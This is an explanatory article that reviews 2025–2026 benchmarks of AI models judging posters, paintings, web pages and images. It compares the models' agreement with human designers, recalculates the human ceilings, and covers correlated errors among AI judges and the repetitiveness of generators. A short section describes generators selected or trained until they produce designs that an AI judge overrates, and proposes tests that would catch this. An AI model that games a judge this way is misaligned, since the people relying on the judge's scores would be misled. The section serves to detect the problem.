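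A retest of an AI judge should repeat the same question and also vary things that ought not to matter, such as the wording or the size of the picture. Developers can make a model's answers almost perfectly repeatable by turning off the randomness in how it picks words, but the model may still change its verdict when someone rewords the question.

Testing a judge on a new field is harder than testing it on new works in a familiar one. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on flower-and-bird paintings, using the model's own comparisons and no human labels, then tested it on flower-and-bird, landscape and figure paintings. Its correlation with the experts rose from 0.453 to 0.686 on landscapes and from 0.568 to 0.713 on figures. In a separate experiment, training the same base model on either oil paintings or sketches improved its results on the other. What the model learned evidently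 carried over to other kinds of picture, but all of these pictures are meant to be looked at for their own sake. A bus timetable would be a more demanding test, because the judge would have to consider what passengers need.

### Whether agreement between models is evidence

Replacing the experts with several AI judges could save money, but the judges' agreement may not make their judgements reliable. In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how far models agree about K-pop (South Korean pop music). They had 28 configurations of vision-language models compare 278 music videos by 14 girl groups without the sound, and six configurations of audio models compare 373 songs. The models compared only works by the same group, five times in each order, and didn't receive the titles.

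The video models agreed a good deal, with Kendall's *W* between 0.47 and 0.77 depending on the group. For the audio models it was between 0.14 and 0.43. These figures aren't directly comparable, since *W* tends to be higher when there are fewer judges. The gap is wider when *W* is converted, using the formula above, to the average correlation between two models, which was roughly 0.45 to 0.76 for video and just below zero to 0.31 for audio.

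The video models might agree because they all have good taste, or because they all favour bright colours and expensive sets. The study collected no human judgements that could separate these explanations. The 28 configurations also came from only five model families, since the study counted different sizes and settings of the same model separately. Of the 28, 26 are based at least partly on Alibaba's work, including the InternVL3.5 and MiniCPM-V-4.5 configurations, which are built on its Qwen3 language models. Wang and colleagues did compare the rankings with the YouTube view counts of 64 videos by three groups about a week after release. The correlations were positive, from 0.36 to 0.66, but only one was statistically significant after they corrected for making three comparisons. Views also depend on how famous a group was at the time.

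Research on other tasks gives reason to expect AI judges to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This was more common among models with the same developer or base architecture, and among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two differently designed kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than either agreed with human labels.

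*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put a number on the problem for a language task. The errors of any two of its nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected fewer than one if they had been independent.

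Nobody has established the corresponding figure for design, and human experts share mistakes too, especially if they went to the same schools. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. It would be stronger evidence if the models had been trained differently and also agreed with people who had not seen their verdicts. For the K-pop videos, researchers could ask choreographers and film editors to rank the same clips. They could also re-edit a few clips badly and check whether the models rank them lower.

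### Checking verdicts against results

An AI judge trained on art directors' choices can share their mistakes, such as a preference for pale lettering, and still pass every comparison with them. Only evidence from outside that group can reveal these mistakes. It could come from a street trial, a usability test in which people try to complete a task, or an A/B test.

These results are noisy, so a tester must also check that the answer key is reliable. Suppose one web page has a true sign-up rate of 10% and another has 11%. Each page needs about 7,500 visitors before that difference is twice its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. With 1,000 visitors each, the worse page would quite often get more sign-ups, and a judge who picked the better one would be marked wrong.

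*The Tasteful Agent* bases its correct answers on outcomes and checks them in two ways. First, two people reviewed 100 of the questions after reading what had happened with each option. They agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 judgements where they had a clear opinion. This supports the answer key, but it doesn't show how often people would have chosen correctly in advance. Second, Pan and colleagues gave the correct choices as advice to an AI agent working on 41 programming tasks, and its success rate rose from 14.6% to 39.0%. This shows that the decisions in the test affect results, though the case was a favourable one because the advice came from earlier attempts at the same tasks.

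In a similar check for design, designers would revise one set of posters with the judge's advice and another without it, then display both sets on the street. If the posters revised with the advice were no easier to read, the judge's agreement with experts would be of little use to the committee.

### Designs made to please the judge

All these checks use designs that nobody made to score well with the judge. Once a developer uses a judge to select designs or train a model that makes them, the designs that reach people include ones the judge overrates as well as good ones. The last step is to select or train with the judge deliberately, as a test.

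For each of fifty briefs, the developer could take three posters from a generator: a single attempt, the one the judge scores highest out of 16, and the one it scores highest out of 256. Experts would see the three in random order, without the scores, and rank them. If the judge is sound, they should usually prefer the poster chosen from 256. If they prefer the one chosen from 16, choosing from more posters has begun to favour designs that the judge overrates. The developer should then repeat the test with a generator trained on the judge's scores, since training can produce kinds of design that selection would never find.

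The experts should first inspect the winning posters one by one to find errors such as a garbled date or a sixth finger. They should then view all the winners together on a wall to find repetition, such as the same deep blue sky in forty of the fifty posters.

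## How closely AI judgements match those of designers and artists

In October 2026, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, chose the same item as the experts in 94.8% of TasteBench's pairs. Five months earlier, another team had reported that the same model agreed with panels of designers on 53.9% of pairs, where random guessing would score 50%. The difference must come from the tests, so a published score means little unless we know what the researchers asked and how well another expert would have done.

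### What ten designers agreed on

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) ran the harder of these two tests in *TASTE*. They gave 720 prompts for posters, logos, flyers, presentations and similar work to four image generators released the previous winter. Ten professional designers with four to ten years' experience judged the results. The designers came from Contra, a hiring platform run by Ben Huffman, who co-wrote the paper.

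The designers worked in two panels of five. For each prompt, they compared the four designs in all six possible pairs, without seeing the generators' names, and had to choose one design from each pair. One panel spent about 13 hours on 320 prompts, or roughly 25 seconds per choice including reading time, compared with nine seconds in DesignPref.

The prompts for both panels stated the design's purpose. The style panel's prompts also described the look it should have, while the description panel's described the layout literally. Each designer judged one criterion at a time, on 80 prompts used only for that criterion.

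| Criterion | Panel | Pairs on which two designers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Requested text present and correct | Description | 61% |
| Layout matches the prompt | Description | 59% |
| Overall preference | Description | 58% |
| Overall preference | Style | 58% |
| Mood and tone | Style | 57% |
| Colours match the prompt | Description | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Style | 56% |
| Quality of the typography | Style | 56% |
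| Colour harmony | Style | 55% |

These percentages are calculated from the average Kendall's tau between two designers' rankings, because two people with a tau of *t* agree on (1 + *t*) ÷ 2 of their pairs. Agreement was weak, but on every criterion it was far too high to be chance. Zhu and colleagues also calculated tau for other sets of rankings, and it converts to about 57% agreement for people ranking sushi, 61% for films and 65% for AI pictures that resemble photographs.

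Designers agreed most about whether the requested words appeared and were spelled correctly, which anyone can check, but they still agreed on only 61% of pairs. This is probably in part because they had to choose a winner even when the text was correct in both designs.

The designers also disagreed about how serious faults were. For 160 of the prompts, each designer marked whether an image departed from the prompt in any way and, if so, whether the departure was minor or major. One designer called 3% of the images' departures major, and another called 26% major. Most of the disagreement was about whether an image had a minor fault or none.

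Panel members may agree only weakly because they share a rough ranking and depart from it at random, or because they fall into camps with opposite tastes. To tell which, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles in the majority's preferences, where design A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles appeared for 6 to 15% of prompts, compared with about 21% expected if everyone had ranked at random. They conclude that there were no camps, but this doesn't follow. If three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite one, the majority always sides with the three, so no cycle appears. The result counts against three or more camps of similar size, but it can't rule out two, such as lovers of psychedelic posters and lovers of plain ones.

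### Ready-made judges and a trained one

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine existing systems on the same 4,320 pairs. They counted a system as right when its choice matched that of most of the five designers. Six were vision-language models, which received the prompt, the criterion and both designs. The other three were the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, PickScore and HPSv2.1, a version of HPSv2.

| System | Agreement with the majority |
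|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 52.5% |
| PickScore | 52.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 50.9% |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 49.9% |

With this many pairs, each figure has a margin of error of at least 1.5 percentage points, so most of the differences between systems could be due to chance. Making Qwen3-VL eight times larger didn't help. The LAION predictor did worst on whether the requested text was correct, at 41.1%. It never receives the prompt, and something else about the designs with worse text evidently raised their scores.

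Zhu and colleagues' test is too narrow to support their conclusion that no kind of ready-made system can yet predict designers' preferences well. All six vision-language models they tested were open-weight, and the largest had about 33 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They didn't test any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which do much better than small open models in other tests of visual judgement.

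The team also trained a small preference model on the designers' choices. They trained only a small network on top of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. On pairs held back from training, versions that scored each design separately and compared the scores matched the designers' choices at most 58.3% of the time, while a version that took in both designs at once matched them 61.1% of the time. A network that takes in both designs can learn rules that depend on the combination, such as choosing the design with legible text when the other's text is garbled.

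### How well another designer would do

The 61.1% should be read against the human ceiling, which Zhu and colleagues put at 74.1%. They conclude that their model has captured roughly half of the available signal. They describe the ceiling as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but their formula divides the number of votes for the winner by five, so it includes each designer's own vote in the majority they are compared with.

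The five designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. The formula credits a designer with 100%, 80% and 60% agreement on these pairs:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

Leaving out the designer being judged makes no difference on the 5–0 and 4–1 pairs. On a 3–2 pair, it makes a large one. If the designer is one of the three, the other four are tied at 2–2, which counts as half. If the designer is one of the two, the other four are 3–1 against them, which counts as zero. Agreement on these pairs is therefore 3/5 × 0.5 + 2/5 × 0, or 0.3, and the total becomes:

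0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.602

One way to check the paper's formula is to apply it to five people who choose by tossing coins. They would split 5–0 on 6.25% of pairs, 4–1 on 31.25% and 3–2 on 62.5%. The paper's formula would give a ceiling of 69%, while the corrected calculation gives exactly 50%, which is the best anyone can do at predicting a coin toss.

The comparison also depends on how the researchers measured the model's 61.1%. They scored the model against the majority vote of all five designers, and the model had no vote of its own. Its score of 60.2% on pairs where the designers split 3–2 is consistent with this, since a model scored against each designer's individual vote could not exceed 60% on those pairs.

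The fairest human comparison is therefore a sixth designer, scored against the same five. Nobody recruited one, but the score can be estimated from how the five split their votes. The estimate assumes that each pair of designs has its own probability that a designer from this pool would choose the first one. The vote splits show how much these probabilities vary, and given that variation, a sixth designer would match the majority on an estimated 61 to 62% of pairs. This is slightly higher than 60.2% because the majority vote of five designers is less affected by chance than that of four.

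| Vote | Share of pairs | Own vote included | Own vote left out | Sixth designer (estimate) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% | 64% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% | 56% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 61–62% | 61.1% |

On these figures, the trained model predicted the panel's judgements about as well as another designer would have, instead of falling 13 points short. The ready-made systems also look less weak, as HPSv2.1's 54.3% is more than a third of the way from guessing to a new designer's score.

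The model's 61.1% score should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, the model did worse than a sixth designer probably would on the pairs where all five designers agreed, which is where shared taste should show most clearly, and better on the pairs where the panel was almost evenly divided. Some of its success on those close pairs may be luck. Second, 61.1% was the best result among several versions that the team compared on the same held-back pairs. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the model's accuracy. The three other versions in the paper's comparison scored between 58.0% and 58.6%.

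A model could score above the human ceiling if it learned what these designers have in common without any one designer's quirks, since it could then predict the majority view better than any of them. But a test on which a professional designer would score about 62% can't distinguish well between a superb judge and a decent one.

### Choosing the best and worst picture

In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap between models and experts. Their test, also from May 2026, has 400 tasks and 1,195 images. Each task shows about three images of the same subject, and the judge picks the best and the worst. Ten experts judged each task independently, and their consensus became the answer key. The tasks cover fine art, photography and illustration. According to ACTION, an AI-security institute that works with the team, they include calligraphy, anime and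 pixel art.

The researchers showed the models each set of images in three random orders. A model scored a point only if it identified both the best and the worst image in all three. The strongest of 20 general-purpose models and six dedicated scoring models succeeded on 26.5% of tasks, compared with 68.9% for human experts. According to a summary of a blog post by Feng and colleagues, the strongest model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and models did worst on illustration.

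A score of 26.5% is better than it looks, because a model had to pick the best and worst of three images correctly in all three orders. Random guessing would succeed about once in six tries for a single order and about once in 216 for all three. A model that was right 64% of the time in any one order would score only about 26% if its mistakes in different orders were unrelated. The strongest model's success rate in a single order must lie between 26.5%, if it gave the same answers in every order, and about 75%. The models' answers did vary with the order of the images, so the true figure is probably well above 26.5%.

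Inconsistency is still a fault. A festival committee would be right to stop using an AI judge that picked a different winner each time the entries were shuffled. Averaging the judge's answers over several orders may help, but only better training will help a judge that consistently prefers bad pictures.

The experts' 68.9% also depends on how they took the test. If each expert judged a set only once, they had an easier task than a model that had to be right three times. If an expert's own choice helped set the answer key, their score is too high for the same reason as the ceiling in *TASTE*, though one vote matters less among ten people than among five. Neither point is likely to explain the 42-point gap.

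Training on experts' choices helped here too. When Feng and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 2,000 expert examples, it came close to the accuracy of an open model with 397 billion parameters. This suggests that models can learn some of what experts respond to from fairly few examples, though even the best model in the study was far behind the experts.

Feng and colleagues chose this format after an experiment with eight experts, whose scores for single images matched their own direct comparisons poorly. Zhao and colleagues' findings with Chinese paintings are consistent with this. An AI judge that scores pictures one at a time may therefore be copying the less reliable kind of human judgement.

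### Finding what is wrong

An AI judge that picks the worse of two designs may still be unable to identify what is wrong with it. An and colleagues tested this in AesEval-Bench, published in March 2026. They altered professional designs one to three times each, by moving an element or changing a font or colour. Human annotators then voted on whether each altered design had a fault in any of twelve respects, such as balance, contrast or legibility.

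GPT-5 did best of the general-purpose models. It was right 72.5% of the time about whether a design had a given fault, and 69.9% of the time when choosing the faulty region from four options, one of which was "none". It did much worse at drawing a box around the fault. The score for this task was the area that the model's box shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. GPT-5 averaged 0.20, which is what two boxes of equal size would score if each covered a third of the other.

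GPT-5's 72.5% may be less impressive than it sounds. An and colleagues trained a small model only on flawed designs, and it scored 20.7% on the same yes-or-no question. The model had probably learned to report a fault in every design. If so, "no fault" was the correct answer 79.3% of the time, and a judge that always gave that answer would have outscored GPT-5.

The results for locating faults don't have this problem, and training improved them a lot. An and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions with answers and explanations that linked each fault to a place in the design. Its average overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.22, slightly above GPT-5's. Without the explanations, the same training raised it only to 0.08. This supports the case for critique made by Quist's lesson, which gave the reason and the location together. Another AI model wrote the explanations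 using the known location of each alteration, so people didn't have to write them by hand.

GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is no longer a leading model. But locating faults seems to be harder for models than judging a design overall, and a designer needs to know where a problem is to fix it.

### Rating screens on a scale

*MLLM as a UI Judge* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, October 2025) reports a more encouraging result. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 11B rated interfaces within one point of people's ratings, on a seven-point scale, more than 75% of the time. The people were 500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They rated 30 screens on nine qualities, including ease of use, trustworthiness and aesthetic pleasure.

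This measure is too loose to show much. Professionals had designed most of the screens, and the researchers dropped the others from the analysis, so nearly all the remaining screens got high marks. The average human ratings for ease of use, clarity, visual hierarchy and memorability all fell between 5.8 and 6.3. A judge that gave every screen a 6 would have been within one point of all these averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to this when rating ease of use, giving every screen in one category a 7.

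The comparisons between screens are more informative. Luera and colleagues asked the models which of two screens was better on each quality, and the models did better when the human ratings were further apart. They recommend using such models to supplement early user research, particularly for screens that nobody would otherwise test, but not to replace people. That seems sensible, since the models are most useful for finding big differences. The study is about what ordinary users like, so it can't show whether the models share designers' judgement. *AUV-Bench* (2026) reports moderate agreement between frontier models and professional designers when both score interfaces.

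### Whether a picture suits its use

Current models do best on questions about whether an image suits its intended use. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) tests this for stated purposes and audiences. In one example, a judge has to notice that an elegant dress is mourning dress, and so a poor choice for festive evening wear. The team wrote 1,060 cases and kept 301. They rejected cases that a judge could answer without the image or from the image's quality alone.

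In most cases the answer was yes or no, and 62% of those answers were "no".

| Judge | Correct answers | Share of yes-or-no cases answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.7% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.8% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.4% | 21% |
| Always answering "no" | 59.8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.2% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 42.2% | 45% |
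| ArtQuant-APDD | 29.6% | 59% |
| AesExpert | 18.3% | 67% |

ArtQuant-APDD and AesExpert are specialist models trained to assess the aesthetics of images. All four specialists in the study scored below 30%, which is much worse than guessing. A judge that answered "yes" at random as often as AesExpert did would have been right about 46% of the time.

Hu and colleagues argue that the specialist models scored low because they respond to an image's appeal and ignore its context, so they approve attractive but unsuitable images. The team deliberately included cases where appeal and context conflict. They also counted unclear replies as wrong and used another AI model to help find cases that were too easy. Removing those cases may have made the remaining ones especially hard for weaker models. The specialists were also small models. Two did better than the models they were built from and the other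 two did about the same, so the specialist training didn't cause the low scores, though it did little to raise them.

Claude Opus 5's score of 91.7% is good evidence that a model can take a brief into account, which is central to design judgement. It is weaker evidence that a model can judge form, because much of the difficulty is in knowing what mourning dress looks like or what a symbol means in a particular culture, which a model can learn from text. The correct answers also came from the four researchers who wrote and reviewed the cases, not from a panel of working designers.

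Hu and colleagues had people review models' answers and explanations in 100 cases to check whether the models had sound reasons for their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83 correctly and identified the decisive detail and its significance in 79. The figures were 65 and 55 for GPT-5.2, and 21 and 3 for ArtiMuse, a specialist model.

In a further, harder check, the researchers changed the decisive detail in 36 images so that the right answer went from "no" to "yes". GPT-5.2 changed its answer correctly in 13 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 10, surprisingly few for models that usually gave the right answer to begin with. Both models said "no" too often in the main test. That habit would have produced some correct answers there and some wrong ones here. The edited images may also have been less clear than the originals. Claude Opus 5 was not among the five models checked, so its high score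 may depend less on a habit of saying "no".

### Why the scores are so far apart

Most of the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B's two scores is probably because the options were closer in quality in *TASTE* than in TasteBench. Wu and colleagues used pairs in TasteBench on which the experts were almost always unanimous. In *TASTE*, strong generators had made both designs from the same prompt, and the designers split 3–2 on nearly half the pairs. A model can be good at rejecting poor work but almost useless for choosing between two good designs. Part of the gap may also be due to file names that revealed some of TasteBench's answers.

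The scoring rule can change a result just as much. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the order of the two designs, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the same position both times, and so picked a different design, on 68% of pairs. *TASTE* counts each of these pairs as half right. On the remaining 32%, the model agreed with the designers 61% of the time. *The Tasteful Agent* uses a stricter rule that requires the right answer in both orders. Under that rule, the same answers would score about 20% (0.32 × 0.61) instead of 53.9%, and guessing would score 25%. Both rules are valid, but their scores are not comparable.

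Results also depend on whose judgement the model has to match. *Undertone* (September 2026) combined the ratings of six open models that had not been trained on the photographs they rated. The combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.835 with a crowd's average ratings, compared with 0.620 for the LAION predictor. Averaging over many raters removes most individual quirks, and a large set of photographs includes many that are clearly good or bad. Open models may therefore predict a crowd's average opinion of photographs quite well and still fail to predict five designers' choice between two similar posters.

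Finally, the models have improved. *AesCanvas* gives the clearest evidence because it tested older and newer models on the same questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 19 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.2. The 26.5% on the Visual Aesthetic Benchmark came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and TasteBench was already testing Claude Sonnet 5 by October. It would be a mistake to quote that score as the limit of what AI can do at the end of 2026.

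Newer models may not have improved as much at close comparisons as at questions of suitability. A newer model may know more about mourning dress without being any better at seeing which of three ink drawings has the surest line. Someone could settle this by running the newest models on the same 400 tasks in the same three orders, and also reporting how often each model was right in a single order.

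## Whether good judgement leads to good design

A model that can tell which of three ink drawings has the surest line may still draw badly. Judging is easier in one respect, because a critic can reject a design after finding one serious fault, while the designer has to avoid them all. If a web page depends on 20 decisions and a designer gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will be right on only 36% of pages (0.95²⁰).

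A system can also make good work that it can't recognise as good. If one in ten of a generator's posters is good, a batch of 16 will contain at least one good poster 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), and a reliable judge could find it. But if the generator never makes an original poster, the judge can only pick the best of the unoriginal ones. Judgement therefore improves a system's designs only if the system can act on it, or if its attempts differ enough for the judge's choice to matter.

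### Four tasks on the same web pages

*AUV-Bench*, published in September 2026, tests judging and making on the same material. The researchers set 12 models four tasks based on 1,395 working web pages:

- Scoring: rate a page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as colour, typography and layout.
- Diagnosis: compare a page with a copy that has added faults, and say which is the damaged one, what kinds of fault it has and where they are.
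- Repair: fix the damaged page by editing its code.
- Generation: build a page from a written brief, using the text and pictures of an existing page but without seeing that page.

The table shows the results for the seven leading models. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred a model's page to a page from another of the 12 models, with ties counting as half.

| Model | Correlation with designers' ratings | Fully correct diagnoses | Successful repairs | Generated pages (out of 5) | Win rate |
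|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 24.7% | 75.6% | 3.13 | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 19.4% | 65.5% | 3.17 | 78.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.57 | 15.2% | 57.3% | 3.18 | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.54 | 9.4% | 54.7% | 3.04 | 78.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.50 | 4.1% | 45.0% | 2.78 | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.54 | 2.9% | 70.0% | 3.08 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.57 | 0.9% | 34.2% | 3.09 | 57.8% |

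Three professional designers rated each page, and the best models' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the designers' average. That sounds modest, but another designer might not have done better. A single designer's rating had a reliability of about 0.37, and the average of three ratings had a reliability of 0.64. A rating by a fourth designer would therefore have a correlation with that average of about √(0.37 × 0.64), or 0.49. (One designer who rated every page would do somewhat better, because their strictness would not vary from page to page.)

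Models that are good at rating whole pages can still miss details. When the researchers deliberately added faults to pages, Qwen3.8-Max gave 86% of them the same overall score as before. Many of the faults were small, such as one heading in a heavier font than its neighbours, so a designer using a five-point scale might also have left the score unchanged.

Claude Opus 5 picked out the damaged page 91% of the time, but its diagnosis was fully correct for only 24.7% of pages. A correct diagnosis had to name exactly the right kinds of fault and mark every fault with a box that closely matched the true region, with no extra boxes. The model succeeded on 37% of pages with one fault, 14% of pages with two or three, and 2% of pages with four to six. Models therefore rarely produce a complete and precise list of faults, but these figures don't measure how far they are behind designers, because a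 designer who circled the faults loosely would fail too.

Claude Opus 5 repaired 75.6% of the damaged pages, three times as many as it had fully diagnosed. One reason is that many faults are visible in the code, such as a heading with a different font weight from its neighbours. Some models can repair a page's appearance with little use of screenshots. When the researchers withheld them, Kimi-K3's success rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, though Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

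Correct diagnoses and successful repairs tended to go together. Ignoring the boxes, the researchers measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two kinds of success are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Phi ranged from 0.07 to 0.44 for the leading models. If a model diagnoses half of all pages correctly and repairs half of all pages, a phi of 0.44 means it repairs 72% of the pages it diagnosed correctly and 28% of the others. With a phi of 0.07, the figures are 53.5% and 46.5%.

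This link doesn't prove that diagnosis helps, because pages with a single fault are easier both to diagnose and to repair. A further experiment controlled for this by having three models repair the same pages with and without their own diagnoses. Correct diagnoses raised the success rate by between 9 and 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Wrong diagnoses lowered Kimi-K3's success rate by 17.5 points.

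The generated pages are harder to evaluate. GPT-5.4 rated them, and the researchers adjusted its ratings because it had scored existing pages about 0.8 points higher than designers did. After the adjustment, the leading models averaged 2.78 to 3.18 out of 5, which the researchers call moderate quality. But the adjustment pulls scores towards the middle, because it replaces each of GPT-5.4's ratings with roughly the average that designers gave to pages with that rating. If GPT-5.4 can't distinguish good pages from excellent ones, both get the same middling score. The designers' average for the original pages would therefore be a fairer comparison than a perfect 5.

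The researchers also had the seven models build pages with Claude Code, which writes and edits code in repeated steps. Scores did not consistently improve, and all were between 3.03 and 3.13. The researchers conclude that the models' design decisions limit them more than their coding tools do, although the adjustment could also hide real improvements.

Claude Opus 5 was the best at diagnosing and repairing faults, but the pages it made had only the fourth-highest win rate. Qwen3.7-Plus tied for the highest correlation with designers' ratings but had the lowest win rate of the seven models. General ability matters, since small open models did badly at nearly everything except, in two cases, scoring. But among the leading models, a developer can't use judging ability to pick the one that makes the best pages.

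### Six image models against prize-winners

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared image models with human designers of a much higher standard. The study used 100 posters from 100 Beste Plakate, a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 works from the ADC Annual Awards, an international prize covering fields such as packaging, books and illustration. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a brief for each work, giving its subject and purpose without specifying its appearance. Six image models then made one picture for each of the 403 briefs.

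GPT-6.1 Sol also scored the pictures and the winning works one at a time, without being told which was which. It used five criteria, and originality counted for 30% of the overall score. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model's average was above or below the prize-winners' average.

| Model | Posters, overall | Posters, originality | ADC works, overall | ADC works, originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
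| ArtArk | +1.4 | −5.8 | +0.4 | −4.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | −2.4 | −13.6 | −0.6 | −6.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 | −3.2 | −14.3 | −0.9 | −6.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −3.1 | −11.8 | −3.3 | −7.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | −3.6 | −15.7 | −2.2 | −9.5 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | −5.8 | −15.4 | −7.8 | −15.0 |

ArtArk's overall lead over the prize-winners is fragile. On the ADC briefs it scored higher than the winning work 148 times and lower 141 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead on posters depends on visual organisation, where it scored 12.8 points above the winners. That advantage adds 1.9 points to its overall score, which is more than its whole lead. All six models beat the winning posters on visual organisation, so either the competition's jury rewards badly organised posters or the AI judge misreads posters with unusual layouts. Only designers' ratings could settle which explanation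 is right, and no designers rated the pictures.

The judge received only one image of each winning work, which might be a detail or a film still, and this puts some winners at a disadvantage. ArtArk's largest leads were in interactive and experiential design, where one image shows the least of what the designers made, though each category had only four works. In packaging, which had 32 works, all six models scored below the winners.

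The researchers also appear to be connected to ArtArk. They work at a Tsinghua University research institute in Shenzhen and the university's design academy, and their paper presents ArtArk as one of six leading commercial models. But they released their code and data through a GitHub account called ArtArk-AI. The account doesn't establish who owns or funds the model, but it is a good reason to discount ArtArk's first place until an independent team repeats the test with human judges.

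The finding about originality is more credible. The judge scored the AI pictures generously on other criteria, and researchers who wanted to promote ArtArk would have had no reason to invent a weakness in it. If originality counted for more than about 43% of the score on posters, or 36% on the ADC works, ArtArk would score below the winners overall. But juries had chosen the winning works from many entries, while each model had one attempt per brief. Most working designers would probably fall short of the winners too. The judge also scored pictures one at a time, so the originality scores don't reflect repetition across pictures.

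### Generic styles

Image models do repeat themselves. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) linked an image generator to a model that describes pictures. The generator made a picture from a sentence, the second model described it in at most 50 words, and the generator made the next picture from that description. The researchers ran 700 of these chains for 100 rounds each, starting from 100 deliberately varied sentences.

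One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room. The final descriptions from all 700 chains fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and city scenes at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". They found similar drift with other pairs of models, and making the descriptions more random did not prevent the drift.

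The pictures were more varied than the figure of 12 suggests. The figure comes from a statistical method that sorts descriptions into groups, and one group covers both domestic scenes and food. The models were also small and already old. More importantly, the second model described each picture but didn't judge whether it was good or still fitted the original sentence. Each description lost some detail, and the generator filled the gap with something common. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett found in the 1930s that people do much the same when they pass on a story from memory. The experiment shows where these models drift when nobody corrects them, but it doesn't test how good their judgement is.

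Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026), in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, object to the comparison with people, arguing that the models' defaults come from image collections that over-represent rich Western countries. They tried to recreate the Bangladeshi artist SM Sultan's paintings of rural life with DALL-E 3, an older image generator. Even with long, detailed prompts, it misrepresented everyday things such as the lungi, a wrapped garment. Both accounts could be right, because chains of people and chains of models may drift for similar reasons even though a model's defaults depend on whose pictures its developers collected.

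Other studies find repetition without any loop. According to *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), one image generator produced nearly the same picture for dissimilar prompts, a woman with a bird in place of a hat. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) gives examples from the more recent GPT-Image-2, which kept using wedding rings and hearts for "marriage", and open arms or released birds for "freedom".

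Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, measured how similar a model's web pages are when it works repeatedly from the same brief. They gave GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 100 briefs, along with the text and pictures to use, and had each model build ten pages per brief. Their measure of variety, the Vendi Score, is 1 if all ten pages are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. For appearance, GPT-5.5's pages averaged 2.4 and Kimi K2.6's 3.2. A judge given ten of GPT-5.5's pages therefore has only roughly two or three different designs to choose from. Pages with the same content are bound to look somewhat alike, so we would need the score for ten human designers with the same brief to know how much of the similarity is due to the models.

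Triaridis and colleagues then tried to increase the variety. An AI model compared existing web pages and listed the features that varied among them. For each new page, the researchers randomly drew a combination of these features, weighted by how often they occur together, and told the generator to use it. The score rose to 4.1 for both models, so they could build more varied pages than they did by default. But more varied pages are not necessarily better. Features from 10,000 simple, computer-made pages produced more variety than features from 484 more realistic ones.

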